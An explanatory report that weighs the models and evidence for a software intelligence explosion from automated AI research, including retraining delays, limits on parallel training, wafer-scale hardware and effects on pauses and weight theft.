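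Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu as finding that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion is impossible if useful experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. A developer with 10²⁹ operations for experiments can run 1,000 experiments of 10²⁶ operations but only ten of 10²⁸. If only experiments near the size of the frontier run are informative, the growth in compute since AlexNet has not let developers run more of them, which also weakens Greenblatt's reply to the wheat example.

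In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, more efficient algorithms do not solve this problem by themselves, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier runs in the same proportion. A developer could instead stop enlarging its frontier run and look for improvements at a size where it has enough compute to run many experiments. It would lose the gains from scale but might progress fast enough to make up for them.

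Davidson and Josephson disagreed about how much researchers can learn from small experiments, and the answer probably depends on the kind of improvement they are testing. Researchers would have struggled to develop today's reasoning models using only models the size of GPT-2, which were too weak to show whether the method worked. But better researchers might learn to extrapolate further from small runs, so Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on compute as mixed.

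### What developers reported by September 2026

Chan and colleagues collected figures from several AI companies. At Anthropic, the share of approved code that AI systems wrote rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic produced both sets of figures itself, and neither measures how much faster research became. A system that writes most of the code may save little time if people still have to choose the experiments and wait for the results.

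Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the effect of AI on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. Of these three factors, Anthropic's 26% is closest to the share of tasks. If AI could do 26% of tasks without help and none of the rest, research capacity could rise at most 1.35-fold with σ = 0 and about 1.8-fold with σ = 0.5, under the formula for the human bottleneck. These figures are rough because AI also speeds up much of the work that people still lead, and the 26% still needs some supervision.

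Some of the remaining tasks are difficult. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 failed some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days. They also report that models that do well on benchmarks do not always make real work more productive.

In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues studied when AI systems could by themselves keep speeding up AI progress, without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Citing this work, Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. To settle the question, they want companies to disclose how they divide research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers. They also say there is no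 direct evidence of how much long training runs would slow a company whose research was fully automated.

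## Models of the delay caused by retraining

AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own work, but many of their discoveries take effect only when the developer trains a new model. If training takes months, it delays this feedback loop by months, however fast the research goes.

### The condition for acceleration

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with an imaginary AI system that writes one research paper a month. Its first two papers, which take two months, double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two such systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four systems need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down.

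If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the second takes three papers, which two systems write in a month and a half. Each doubling then takes 75% as long as the one before, so endless doublings would take a total of 2 / (1 − 0.75), or eight months. Real software would reach physical limits before then.

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input, meaning all the research effort so far, doubles once. If research speeds up in proportion to software, then

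length of each doubling = length of the previous one × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, the same condition that Chan and colleagues use. With r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, while with r = 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare past gains in efficiency with the growth in the number of researchers. Their estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Counting new capabilities and improvements made after pretraining raises their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers would no longer get more chips for experiments each year. That range leaves open whether progress would accelerate. *The software intelligence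 explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) argues that all such estimates so far rest on flawed data and models.

Even if r is above 1, long training runs could slow the loop. Each generation of AI may be able to design a successor only somewhat better than itself, and the developer has to train that successor before it can help design the next one.

### From five doublings to six

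Davidson examined this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He treats each generation as two stages, improving the software and then retraining. AI progress becomes twice as fast only if both stages take half as long.

Suppose a generation takes nine months of software work and three months of training. Davidson estimates that software efficiency has to double about five times before software research goes twice as fast. After five doublings, the software work takes four and a half months, but the training run still takes three. The developer then uses a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the compute, in half the time. The whole cycle now takes six months, half as long as before, but getting there took six doublings rather than the five needed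 without retraining. By this reckoning, retraining makes acceleration about 20% slower.

In general, if research speeds up twofold after N doublings, retraining raises the number to N + 1. The share of software progress that goes into shorter runs is about 5% when N is 20 and half when N is 1. Retraining therefore has the largest effect on the most extreme forecasts, and it never turns acceleration into a slowdown.

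The figure of five comes from a formula that Davidson and Houlden (2025) explain in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*:

1/N = p × (1 − 1/r)

Here p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. They set it at 0.3 to allow for the parallelisation penalty and the shortage of compute for experiments. With r = 2.5, N is about 5.6. They chose 2.5 as close to the median of their estimates of r above 1, but in the distribution they give, the median of the values above 1 is 1.9, which makes N about 7. With their overall median for r of 1.2, N is 20.

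The step from N to N + 1 also depends on what counts as a doubling. Davidson and Houlden measure software by how many extra copies of a model would be equally useful. They assume that software doubles every three months on this measure, while training efficiency doubles every six. Training efficiency therefore doubles once for every two doublings of software, so halving the length of the training run would take two doublings, and five would become seven.

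Davidson and Houlden added the N + 1 rule to a simulation that draws r and other uncertain quantities at random. Software alone produced at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year in 56% of cases without retraining and 57% with it. For ten years' worth, the share was 17% without retraining and 19% with it. The rule slows acceleration, but it also softens later slowdowns, because a developer whose progress is slowing has time for longer training runs. The simulation allows training runs to become arbitrarily short.

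### Why the spreadsheet models give longer delays

Davidson's note also contains two spreadsheet models, in which retraining doubles or triples the length of the explosion. They start just after a developer has spent 100 days and 10²⁹ operations training a system that can do all AI research. In the model without retraining, the developer uses all the chips for research, and every discovery improves the AI researchers at once. In the model with retraining, the developer uses half the chips for research and the other half to keep training the system with the latest methods. The AI researchers' productivity rises in proportion to the total effective compute that has gone into the system.

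Better methods take effect slowly at first. After 60 days, the training software is four times as efficient. But half the chips have added only 30 days' worth of computation to the original 100, mostly with earlier, less efficient software, so total effective compute has risen by just 60%.

The table gives the months until software becomes infinitely good in each model.

| | N = 4.3 | N = 3 | N = 2 | N = 1.5 |
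|---|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling of software, with research labour held fixed | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Explosion without retraining | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Explosion with retraining, after a 30-day first run | 16 | 10 | not given | 3.2 |
| Explosion with retraining, after a 100-day first run | 27 | 16 | 10 | 4.6 |

These delays are much longer than 20% because the spreadsheets start with software already improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, but with a first training run as long as runs were then. In the two-stage analysis, developers shorten their runs as research speeds up, so by that point a 100-day run would have shrunk to about ten days. Davidson considers the spreadsheets more suitable if AI takes over research suddenly, and the two-stage analysis more suitable if it does so gradually.

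Part of the delay may come from a shortage of chips rather than from waiting. Without retraining, the length of the explosion is roughly N times the first doubling time, divided by ln 2. Giving research only half the chips would double the first doubling time and so the total length. This could explain the whole delay after a 30-day run, and would leave a factor of about 1.6 unexplained after a 100-day run. A developer could remove this part of the delay by buying more chips. However, Davidson writes that both models start with the same doubling time, so it is unclear how much of the delay the shortage explains.

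The spreadsheet could also understate the delay, because in it the developer keeps adding to the same model and never starts from scratch. Davidson mentions that Ege Erdil has built a version in which the developer must do so. The figures are approximate, since the note's table shows effective compute rising 13-fold in 200 days, while its text gives 100-fold.

### Shorter runs, overlapping research and fine-tuning

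Eth and Davidson give an example of how a developer could split a gain in efficiency between faster training and a better model. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the next run could take a third of the time and still use ten times the effective compute. The new model would be better than the old one, though less capable than if the developer had trained it for as long as the old one.

This works only if using less compute shortens the run. Under Zhang and colleagues' law, halving the compute by reducing the model and the data equally cuts the number of sequential updates by only about 17%. If signal delays already limit training speed, halving the run's length would take nearly four doublings of efficiency instead of one, and Davidson's five doublings would become almost nine. He warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers cannot spread training over enough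 chips.

Savings in data help more than savings in model size. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* describes software progress as reaching the same capability with less compute and less data. If the whole twofold saving came from halving the data, the number of updates would fall by about 31%.

Developers would also have a strong reason to choose shorter runs. When software doubles every month, the 1/g formula for the longest sensible run gives about six weeks, even if hardware does not improve, so a developer in Davidson's spreadsheet would be unlikely to start another 100-day run. But his starting point of about three months may be too short for the largest models, since Epoch AI's trend implies runs of about seven months by October 2026.

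The two-stage analysis assumes that research stops during training, which Davidson says is unrealistic. If research and training overlap, four months of software work and a two-month run can produce a new model every four months instead of every six. This benefit is limited because research and training compete for the same chips, and a discovery made just after a run begins may have to wait for the next one. The AIs doing the research also stay at their old level of capability until the new model is ready.

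Fine-tuning, better prompts and better tools can improve an existing model without a new pretraining run. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often helped on particular tasks as much as multiplying training compute by more than five, and occasionally by about 100. Such gains could keep an intelligence explosion going during the months that a long training run takes.

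It is more doubtful that improvements made after pretraining could replace new pretraining altogether. Davidson and Houlden expect strong diminishing returns if the underlying model stays the same. They estimate that these improvements raise r from 2.8 to 4, so they supply about 30% of the total. The same share of their final median of 1.2 would be about 0.4, far below what acceleration requires. This is only a rough guide, because they think a shortage of chips for experiments would hold back this kind of research less than other kinds.

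### Runs that cannot get shorter

Reinforcement learning on day-long tasks could set a minimum length for a training run. More efficient training software does not shorten such a run if most of each task is spent waiting for outside programs or experiments.

Suppose the first generation needs four months of software work, each later generation needs half as much as the one before, and every training run takes two months.

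| Generation | Software work (months) | Cycle with a two-month run | Cycle if the run also halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 2.008 | 0.012 |

If the length of the training run halves with each generation, any number of generations fits into 12 months. If the run cannot get shorter, every cycle takes at least two months, and ten generations take 28 months. Training then takes up almost all of the later cycles, so making the AI researchers even faster barely shortens them.

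However, the developer could use its faster researchers to make each generation a bigger improvement, instead of making the same improvement sooner. Suppose each cycle consists of two months of research and a two-month training run, r is 1.5, and there is no parallelisation penalty. Suppose also that the first two months double the total amount of research ever done. Software then improves 2.8-fold in the first cycle, 3.8-fold in the second, 5.7-fold in the third and 11-fold in the fourth.

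A minimum length for training runs therefore rules out infinitely fast progress but does not by itself prevent progress from accelerating. However, the example requires researchers to find an 11-fold improvement in two months without testing any of it in a finished full-size model. A limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, as in Trammell's model, would also make the later gains smaller.

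### More copies and better models

A developer can use better software to shorten training runs, run more copies of a model, or train a more capable one. Growth models usually treat the last two as interchangeable, so that enough copies of a weak model equal a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that by the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

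His model separates efficiency, the research output from each unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. The tasks humans still do limit what efficiency gains alone can achieve, while capability gains alone spread the same AI labour over more tasks. An explosion therefore requires each to improve fast enough, however fast the other improves.

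Tadepalli calculates separate versions of r for efficiency and capability, and both have to exceed 1. For efficiency, he divides its growth rate of 0.92 a year, in natural logarithms, by growth in research staff of 0.86, which gives 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). For capability, he uses measurements by METR, which evaluates AI systems, of the length of task that AI can complete with a 50% success rate. That length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the part due to growing training compute, he gets 3.45 (0.60 to 8.22).

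Both values exceed 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he says this is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of them. A developer cannot use these results to decide how to divide its software gains between efficiency and capability, because every advance in the model raises both in fixed proportions. The results also don't show the effect of retraining, because the model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, and improvements take effect at once.

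If efficiency is the weaker side, however, retraining might matter less than Davidson's spreadsheets suggest, because engineers can reduce the compute a finished model needs, for example by storing its parameters less precisely, and immediately use the savings to run more copies. But Tadepalli's efficiency estimate gives equal weight to studies of training and to the falling price of a given level of performance. That price falls both when developers train better small models and when engineers run old ones more efficiently, and the estimate does not separate the two.

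## What would change if large training runs could not be parallelised

If large training runs could not be spread over many chips, a developer with more money could still run more experiments and more copies of its models, but it could not train a larger model in the same time.

### A mild version and a strict version

Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* describes training as a series of steps, each made up of massively parallel calculations. A limit on parallelism could therefore increase the number of steps or restrict how each step is computed. In the mild version, batches have to stay small, so a run needs many more steps, but developers can still split each step over many chips. In the strict version, even a single step runs well only on one tightly linked machine, such as a rack of 72 GPUs, so the whole run has to fit on that machine.

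In the mild version, extra chips keep some of their value. The work that chips can do in parallel is proportional to the batch size, so batches a tenth of the size keep about a tenth as many chips busy. Developers could use more chips than that at lower efficiency. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rule for clusters short of bandwidth, ten times as many chips would finish each update about five times as fast.

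Signal delays eventually end such gains. The table shows how long a run like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, with 33 trillion tokens and 61 layers, would take if only these delays took time. The two right-hand columns use the lowest and highest estimates of the delay per layer.

| Batch size (tokens) | Updates | Shortest run at 36 µs per layer | Shortest run at 400 µs per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.4 million | 350,000 | 13 minutes | 2.4 hours |
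| 4 million | 8.3 million | 5 hours | 2.3 days |
| 100,000 | 330 million | 8 days | 93 days |
| 4,096 (one document) | 8.1 billion | 205 days | 6.2 years |

The mild version would make frontier training slower and less efficient. It would prevent runs of today's size only if each batch had to shrink to a few documents.

The strict version, which confines each training run to one machine, would limit training much more. Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 35 years to train on a machine with 100 H100s, and DeepSeek-V3 would have taken more than three years on 100 of the GPUs it used. If today's methods stopped working across machines, frontier models would have to be far smaller. Training could also become serial without this loss if someone found a method that worked so well on one machine that developers preferred it to large parallel runs. Either way, buying more chips would no longer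 make the largest run larger.

### Ten times the chips

Suppose a developer trains a model in three months on one machine, then buys nine more machines. Today it could link all ten and train a model with about ten times as much compute in the same three months. Under the Chinchilla rule, the new model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and train on about 3.2 times as much data. In the strict version, the nine new machines could not contribute to the same run. The developer could use them for nine more runs of the old size, or to run ten times as many copies of the finished model.

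To do a single run ten times larger, a developer would have to train for ten times as long or find a machine that completes each step ten times as fast. It could also wait for better software to make training ten times as efficient. That would take about 2.1 years (ln 10 / ln 3) if efficiency tripled each year, or 5.7 years if it rose by a factor of 1.5 each year.

A longer run also commits the developer to an older method. The longest sensible run is 1/g, where g is the combined rate of improvement. In the strict version, cheaper chips do not raise g, because the developer cannot add them to the run. If only software improves, by a factor of 3 each year, the longest sensible run is 1/ln 3 years, or 10.9 months. If software improves by a factor of 1.5 each year, it is about 30 months.

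The next table shows the effective compute of runs that use the same machine and end on the same date, as a multiple of a three-month run's.

| Length of run | Software improves 3 times a year | Software improves 1.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 | 1 |
| 10.9 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 30 months | 0.8 | 4.0 |

When software progress is fast, a 30-month training run yields less effective compute than a three-month run, because the developer has to start it more than two years earlier, with much less efficient methods. Even the best run length yields less than twice the effective compute of a three-month run.

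Once runs reach that length, the physical compute in the largest run can grow only as fast as the machine's speed does. In Epoch AI's records, the speed of each chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, while total training compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year, so most of the growth in training compute would disappear.

### Picking the best of many runs

A developer with ten machines could train the same model ten times, with different random starting weights and a different order of data, and keep the best result. If the results follow a normal distribution, the expected best of n independent runs lies this far above the average:

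| Number of runs | Expected best result, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

Suppose such runs score 70 points on a test on average, with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of ten would score about 70.8 and the best of 100 about 71.3. The first nine extra runs would therefore add about 0.8 points, and the next 90 only about 0.5. The real improvement would be smaller than these scores suggest, because some of the best run's lead would come from luck on that particular test.

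Trammell considers the extreme case of running every possible experiment at once and choosing the best result. Even if each parameter were a single bit, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible settings. With today's storage technology, light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that could hold them all. Each training update builds on the previous ones, and no feasible number of independent guesses can replace that.

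The extra machines are more useful if the developer varies the runs. It could try ten training methods or ten datasets and use the best in its next run. It could also train ten specialists, such as one for programming and another for biology. These uses could be very valuable, but none of them produces a single model trained with ten times the compute.

### Gwern's serial regime

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who has long written about AI scaling, explained in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks* (2024) how training might become serial and who would benefit. He was asking how companies that spend $50 billion or more on GPUs could protect themselves if the best way to train AI changed.

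Training might shift towards search, in which models learn mainly from the results of trying many approaches to a problem. Search usually splits well into independent parts, so existing clusters would suit it. Gwern thought a company might then find it had overpaid by perhaps 20% to put all its GPUs in one place, which he considered no great loss.

A change towards serial training would be much worse for the owners of large clusters. Gwern points out that most important scientific computing is highly serial and that deep learning is an exception, which may not last. He suggests several ways it could end:

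- A second-order optimiser, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, might need much less data or find better solutions, but be hard to spread over many machines.
- A new kind of recurrent network might do better than transformers without having any way to process a whole text at once.
- Models might learn best from millions or billions of updates on tiny batches, perhaps of one example each. Researchers have seen small networks suddenly begin to generalise after very long training, an effect called grokking.
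- Choosing or creating the ideal next example might matter much more than training on large amounts of ordinary data, so large batches would soon stop helping.

According to Liu and colleagues, the recurrent networks on this list could handle inherently serial problems without writing out their reasoning, but recurrence often makes networks harder to train.

Gwern thought the most plausible serial regime would still look mostly like today's deep learning. A run might benefit from a few dozen GPUs, or perhaps a hundred, but adding more would only slow it down. The ideal hardware would then be a single chip that completes each forward and backward pass as fast as possible. He thought Cerebras's chip came closest. Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into many chips, but Cerebras makes one chip from the whole wafer, so data seldom has to leave it.

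In his example, a company trains a serial model for half a year on a chip that takes 1 millisecond per update. A competitor whose GPUs take 50 milliseconds per update would need 25 years to do the same training. The competitor would have to get fast chips of its own, accept a very inefficient parallel version, or give up training and offer the leader its GPUs for running the finished model cheaply.

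Gwern put the probability of a serial regime below 25%, without giving a calculation. He thought that was still high enough for a company spending over $100 billion to put more than $100 million into a hedge. He preferred buying options on future Cerebras hardware, because he believed Cerebras was undervaluing the possibility. A bolder company could also buy some machines immediately and let its researchers look for a serial method. If they found one, it could exercise its options and try to take over the hardware supply. If a competitor found one first, it would at least have machines to train its own model.

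### Fast serial hardware in 2026

Wafer-scale chips have become faster since then, but the published speeds are for inference. Gwern cited a test in which a Cerebras system ran Llama 3.1 70B 20 times as fast as H100s. In its May 2026 share prospectus, Cerebras (2026) claimed speeds up to 15 times those of leading GPU systems on many tasks. In August, Cerebras (2026) announced the CS-4, a rack of three wafers, and claimed up to 30 times the speed of GPUs per user. Both of the company's claims are below the 50-fold gap in Gwern's example.

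Gwern also cited an older test of a program for solving linear equations. Each round took about 2,000 microseconds on a cluster of ordinary processors and 28 on a Cerebras chip. He describes the chip as more than 200 times faster, but by his figures it was about 71 times faster.

A large lead in inference need not carry over to training. A GPU generating one token at a time spends most of its time reading weights from memory, and Cerebras chips have very fast memory. A training update on even one 4,096-token document uses each weight thousands of times after reading it, so arithmetic takes up more of the time. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026), in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, calculate that the wafer then in production could perform 15.6 × 10¹⁵ dense operations a second, an eighth of the advertised figure, which counts skipped multiplications by zero. Eight H100s perform roughly as many, though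 at lower precision.

Memory is a bigger obstacle, because each wafer holds only 44 gigabytes. Training with Adam commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages, so one wafer could train a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the three wafers of a CS-4 hold 132 gigabytes, compared with 20.7 terabytes in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs. At 16 bytes per parameter, the NVIDIA rack could hold a model of about 1.3 trillion parameters during training.

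A developer could put different layers on different wafers, as Cerebras already does when it runs large models. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 360 wafers. Xie and colleagues estimate that Cerebras spends about $450,000 to build each single-wafer system of the previous generation, so 360 would cost about $160 million. Cerebras says a signal takes two microseconds to travel between its newest wafers, so going through all 360 and back would take only about 1.5 milliseconds.

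If only one document is in progress, however, only one wafer works at a time. A wafer performs 15.6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one update of a trillion-parameter model without experts would take about 1.6 seconds. In an NVIDIA rack, all 72 GPUs could share each multiplication. Xie and colleagues put each Rubin GPU at 35 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, although at much lower precision. The GPUs would lose some of that capacity because they have to exchange results, but the rack could still be faster than the wafers. Gwern's case for wafer-scale chips is therefore strongest for small models and for networks that have to process a text one token at a time.

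The next machines should be faster. The CS-4 uses the same basic silicon as its predecessor but runs faster because it has more power and a higher clock rate, according to Tom's Hardware. Reuters' *Cerebras launches new server chip, system designed to speed AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, expects to quadruple speed by the end of 2027. At that rate, hardware would become ten times as fast in a little over two years, about as long as software would take if it improved 3 times a year. But Feldman was talking about inference, and memory is not growing nearly as fast. Xie and colleagues note that Cerebras raised it only from 40 to 44 gigabytes between its second and third generations, because this type of memory has almost stopped shrinking. Cerebras plans to stack another kind of memory on top of the wafer two generations from now.

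Gwern's hedge would now cost much more. He gave Cerebras's last valuation as about $4 billion, but its share sale in May 2026 valued it at over $55 billion, according to Gulf News' *US chip start-up Cerebras to raise $5.5 billion in IPO*. He also ruled out Groq's chips because they are not used for training. NVIDIA, the leading GPU maker, has since licensed Groq's technology and hired from the company in a deal that Xie and colleagues value at about $20 billion or more. NVIDIA therefore now has its own fast serial hardware, though it is for inference rather than training.

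OpenAI has an arrangement that looks much like the hedge. It agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras for more than $20 billion, and Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* reports that it can expand this to 2 gigawatts by 2030. It also received warrants, which are rights to acquire Cerebras shares. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026), OpenAI's stated purpose is to get faster responses when it runs its models, rather than to hedge. If someone discovered a strong serial training method, OpenAI would already have a claim on much of the supply of suitable machines.

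### Large clusters and many weaker models

Gwern argues that during serial training, most of a large cluster would sit idle or run old models of little value. Liu (2025) goes further in *What crash?*, writing that NVIDIA's chips would no longer be relevant to deep learning. That seems too strong, because running a finished model would be as parallel as before. Gwern expects a company that manages to train a serial model to deploy it on its existing GPUs.

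The rest of the cluster might also help with training. If finding the best next example matters most, thousands of GPUs could create and test candidates in parallel while one machine makes the updates. That machine would have to wait for each search, so this would help only if searching made each example much more valuable.

A cluster would also produce a weaker model but could run more copies of it. The cluster that can train a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days can then run 116,000 copies of it. Suppose that in the strict version a single training run could use only a thousandth of the chips. Under the Chinchilla rule, the model and its training data would each be about 32 times smaller. The cluster could then run about 3.7 million copies, and by Erdil's square-root rule each could write up to 5.6 times as fast.

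Developers would therefore have a strong incentive to find work that suits many smaller, weaker models, such as software with thorough tests or proofs that a program can check. A smaller model could still spend longer on inherently serial problems, and its higher speed would help. More copies or more thinking time would not supply knowledge that the model had not learned.

Gwern does not discuss small developers, but the example suggests that many more of them could compete. The nanochat run cost about $3 per GPU-hour. At that price, 100 GPUs for 10.9 months would cost about $2.4 million, which many companies and universities could afford. They could train models as large as anyone's if they had equally good methods, data and machines. Large companies would keep an advantage in serving customers and in research, where they could run many more experiments.

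### Head starts

Gwern argues that whoever had fast serial chips could bring a model to market years ahead of any competitor. His figure of 25 years assumes that the competitor starts immediately and never changes its method, but a competitor would do better to wait for improved software.

If software improvements make training 3 times as efficient each year, a competitor that waits S years before starting needs 25/3^S years to train an equally capable model. It finishes after S + 25/3^S years, which is shortest when S is about 3.0. Training then takes 10.9 months, so the competitor finishes after 3.9 years, or 3.4 years after the leader. If efficiency instead grows 1.5 times a year, the competitor finishes after 8.2 years. Both figures assume that the competitor never gets fast chips but can use the latest methods. The leader's head start is much shorter than 25 years, but it still lasts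 for years, as Gwern concluded.

A head start on the same hardware would matter much less. Suppose a leader begins a 10.9-month run, and a competitor with an identical machine starts three months later with the latest methods. Since software has become 1.32 times as efficient by then, the competitor needs 8.3 months to train an equally capable model and finishes about 11 days after the leader. If the leader's run lasted only three months, the competitor would finish 69 days later. The competitor could not close the remaining gap by renting more chips, as it might today.

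### Pauses and stolen weights

Gwern's essay does not cover pauses in training or the theft of model weights, so the effects described here are inferences from the same example.

A three-month ban on starting new runs would work like a late start. A developer planning a 10.9-month run would lose only about 11 days if research continued during the ban, but the full three months if research stopped too. The developer would also lose three months if the ban halted a run already under way, unless it could bring in better methods when training resumed. Today a developer with spare chips can make up for a pause by adding them to the run, but in the strict version it could not.

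A ban on frontier training runs would be harder to enforce, because inspectors could no longer find them by looking for very large data centres. One Cerebras wafer draws about 25 kilowatts, so 360 would use about 9 megawatts, compared with the 750 megawatts that OpenAI has ordered. If only a few companies could make the fastest machines, inspectors might do better to track who bought them. Limiting the total supply of chips would reduce experiments and copies but do little to shrink the largest run.

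Stealing weights would mainly save time. In the strict version, the computation in a 10.9-month run might cost only a few million dollars, but nobody could repeat the run in a week at any price. A thief with slow machines, like the competitor in Gwern's example, would get an equally capable model more than three years early. The thief could immediately run copies on ordinary GPUs and, with the rest of the training software, continue training from the stolen weights.

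This advantage would shrink as methods improved. If software progress made training 3 times more efficient each year, then after one year anyone with the same machine could train an equally capable model in 3.6 months. The stolen weights would also not make the thief's machines faster, so the leader would pull ahead again with its next model unless the thief stole that one too.

### Automated research

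AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people would be held back if extra chips could not speed up training. The automated company that Greenblatt and Lifland imagine can finish a five-year run in a tenth of a year only by using 50 times as many chips at once, which the strict version rules out.

Progress might still accelerate. If algorithms improved 20 times as fast as they do now, which is Greenblatt's best guess, the longest training run worth doing would fall from 10.9 months to about 17 days. On the same machine, each new model would then get a twentieth as much raw computation. This loss would happen only once, and algorithms improving at the new pace would make up for it in about seven weeks.

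This assumes that research can go 20 times as fast, which is doubtful if researchers must wait for months-long runs to learn what they need to know. They could run shorter experiments on smaller models, but they would miss improvements that appear only in longer runs.

The strict version would make research easier in one respect. Whitfill and Wu found that a software intelligence explosion may be impossible if useful experiments have to grow along with frontier runs, but in the strict version those runs would be small compared with the total supply of chips. A developer with 1,000 machines could test 1,000 ideas at full size at once, whereas today a single full-size test can take up most of a cluster. Each round of experiments would give researchers many more results but would take just as long to finish.

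### Why training is unlikely to become serial

The strongest evidence against the strict version is that large parallel runs already work. Meta used around 16,000 GPUs for one model, and later runs have used many more. Critical batch sizes are in the millions of tokens, and in most experiments they have risen with the amount of data. These results apply to today's methods, so they cannot rule out a better serial method, but it would have to overcome a very large disadvantage.

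Suppose a serial method can use 100 GPUs and a parallel one can use 100,000. In the same time, the parallel run does 1,000 times as much computation, so the serial method has to be about 1,000 times as efficient to produce an equally good model. If software progress triples efficiency each year, that gap is worth more than six years of progress. Running the serial method on a machine 50 times as fast would reduce the gap to 20-fold, which is still large. A serial method would have a better chance if developers ran short of useful data, because extra compute would then improve the parallel run less.

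Developers also have a strong incentive to make any promising serial method parallel, even at the cost of some waste. Since Gwern wrote his essay, several of the developments he thought might make training serial have gone the other way:

- Muon and SOAP, two optimisers that use some of the same ideas as second-order methods, trained stably in NVIDIA's tests with batches so large that AdamW got worse.
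- Apple's researchers found a way to train certain nonlinear recurrent networks in parallel.
- In the tests by Bergsma and colleagues, batches well below the best size made the loss slightly worse. They did not train for billions of updates, so this does not rule out the grokking scenario.

Large clusters would still be useful for training a recurrent network that had to read each text one token at a time, because different chips could process different documents. But training would be much more serial than it is now. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro's number of updates and layers, and documents of 4,096 tokens, a run would take at least 36 days at 36 microseconds per layer, or about 13 months at 400 microseconds.

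Developers also have less need for such networks now that transformers can reason step by step in writing. A model can learn from whole texts in parallel during pretraining and do its long serial computations when it answers a question. Reinforcement learning brings some of this serial computation back into training, but developers can use many chips to run separate attempts at the same time.
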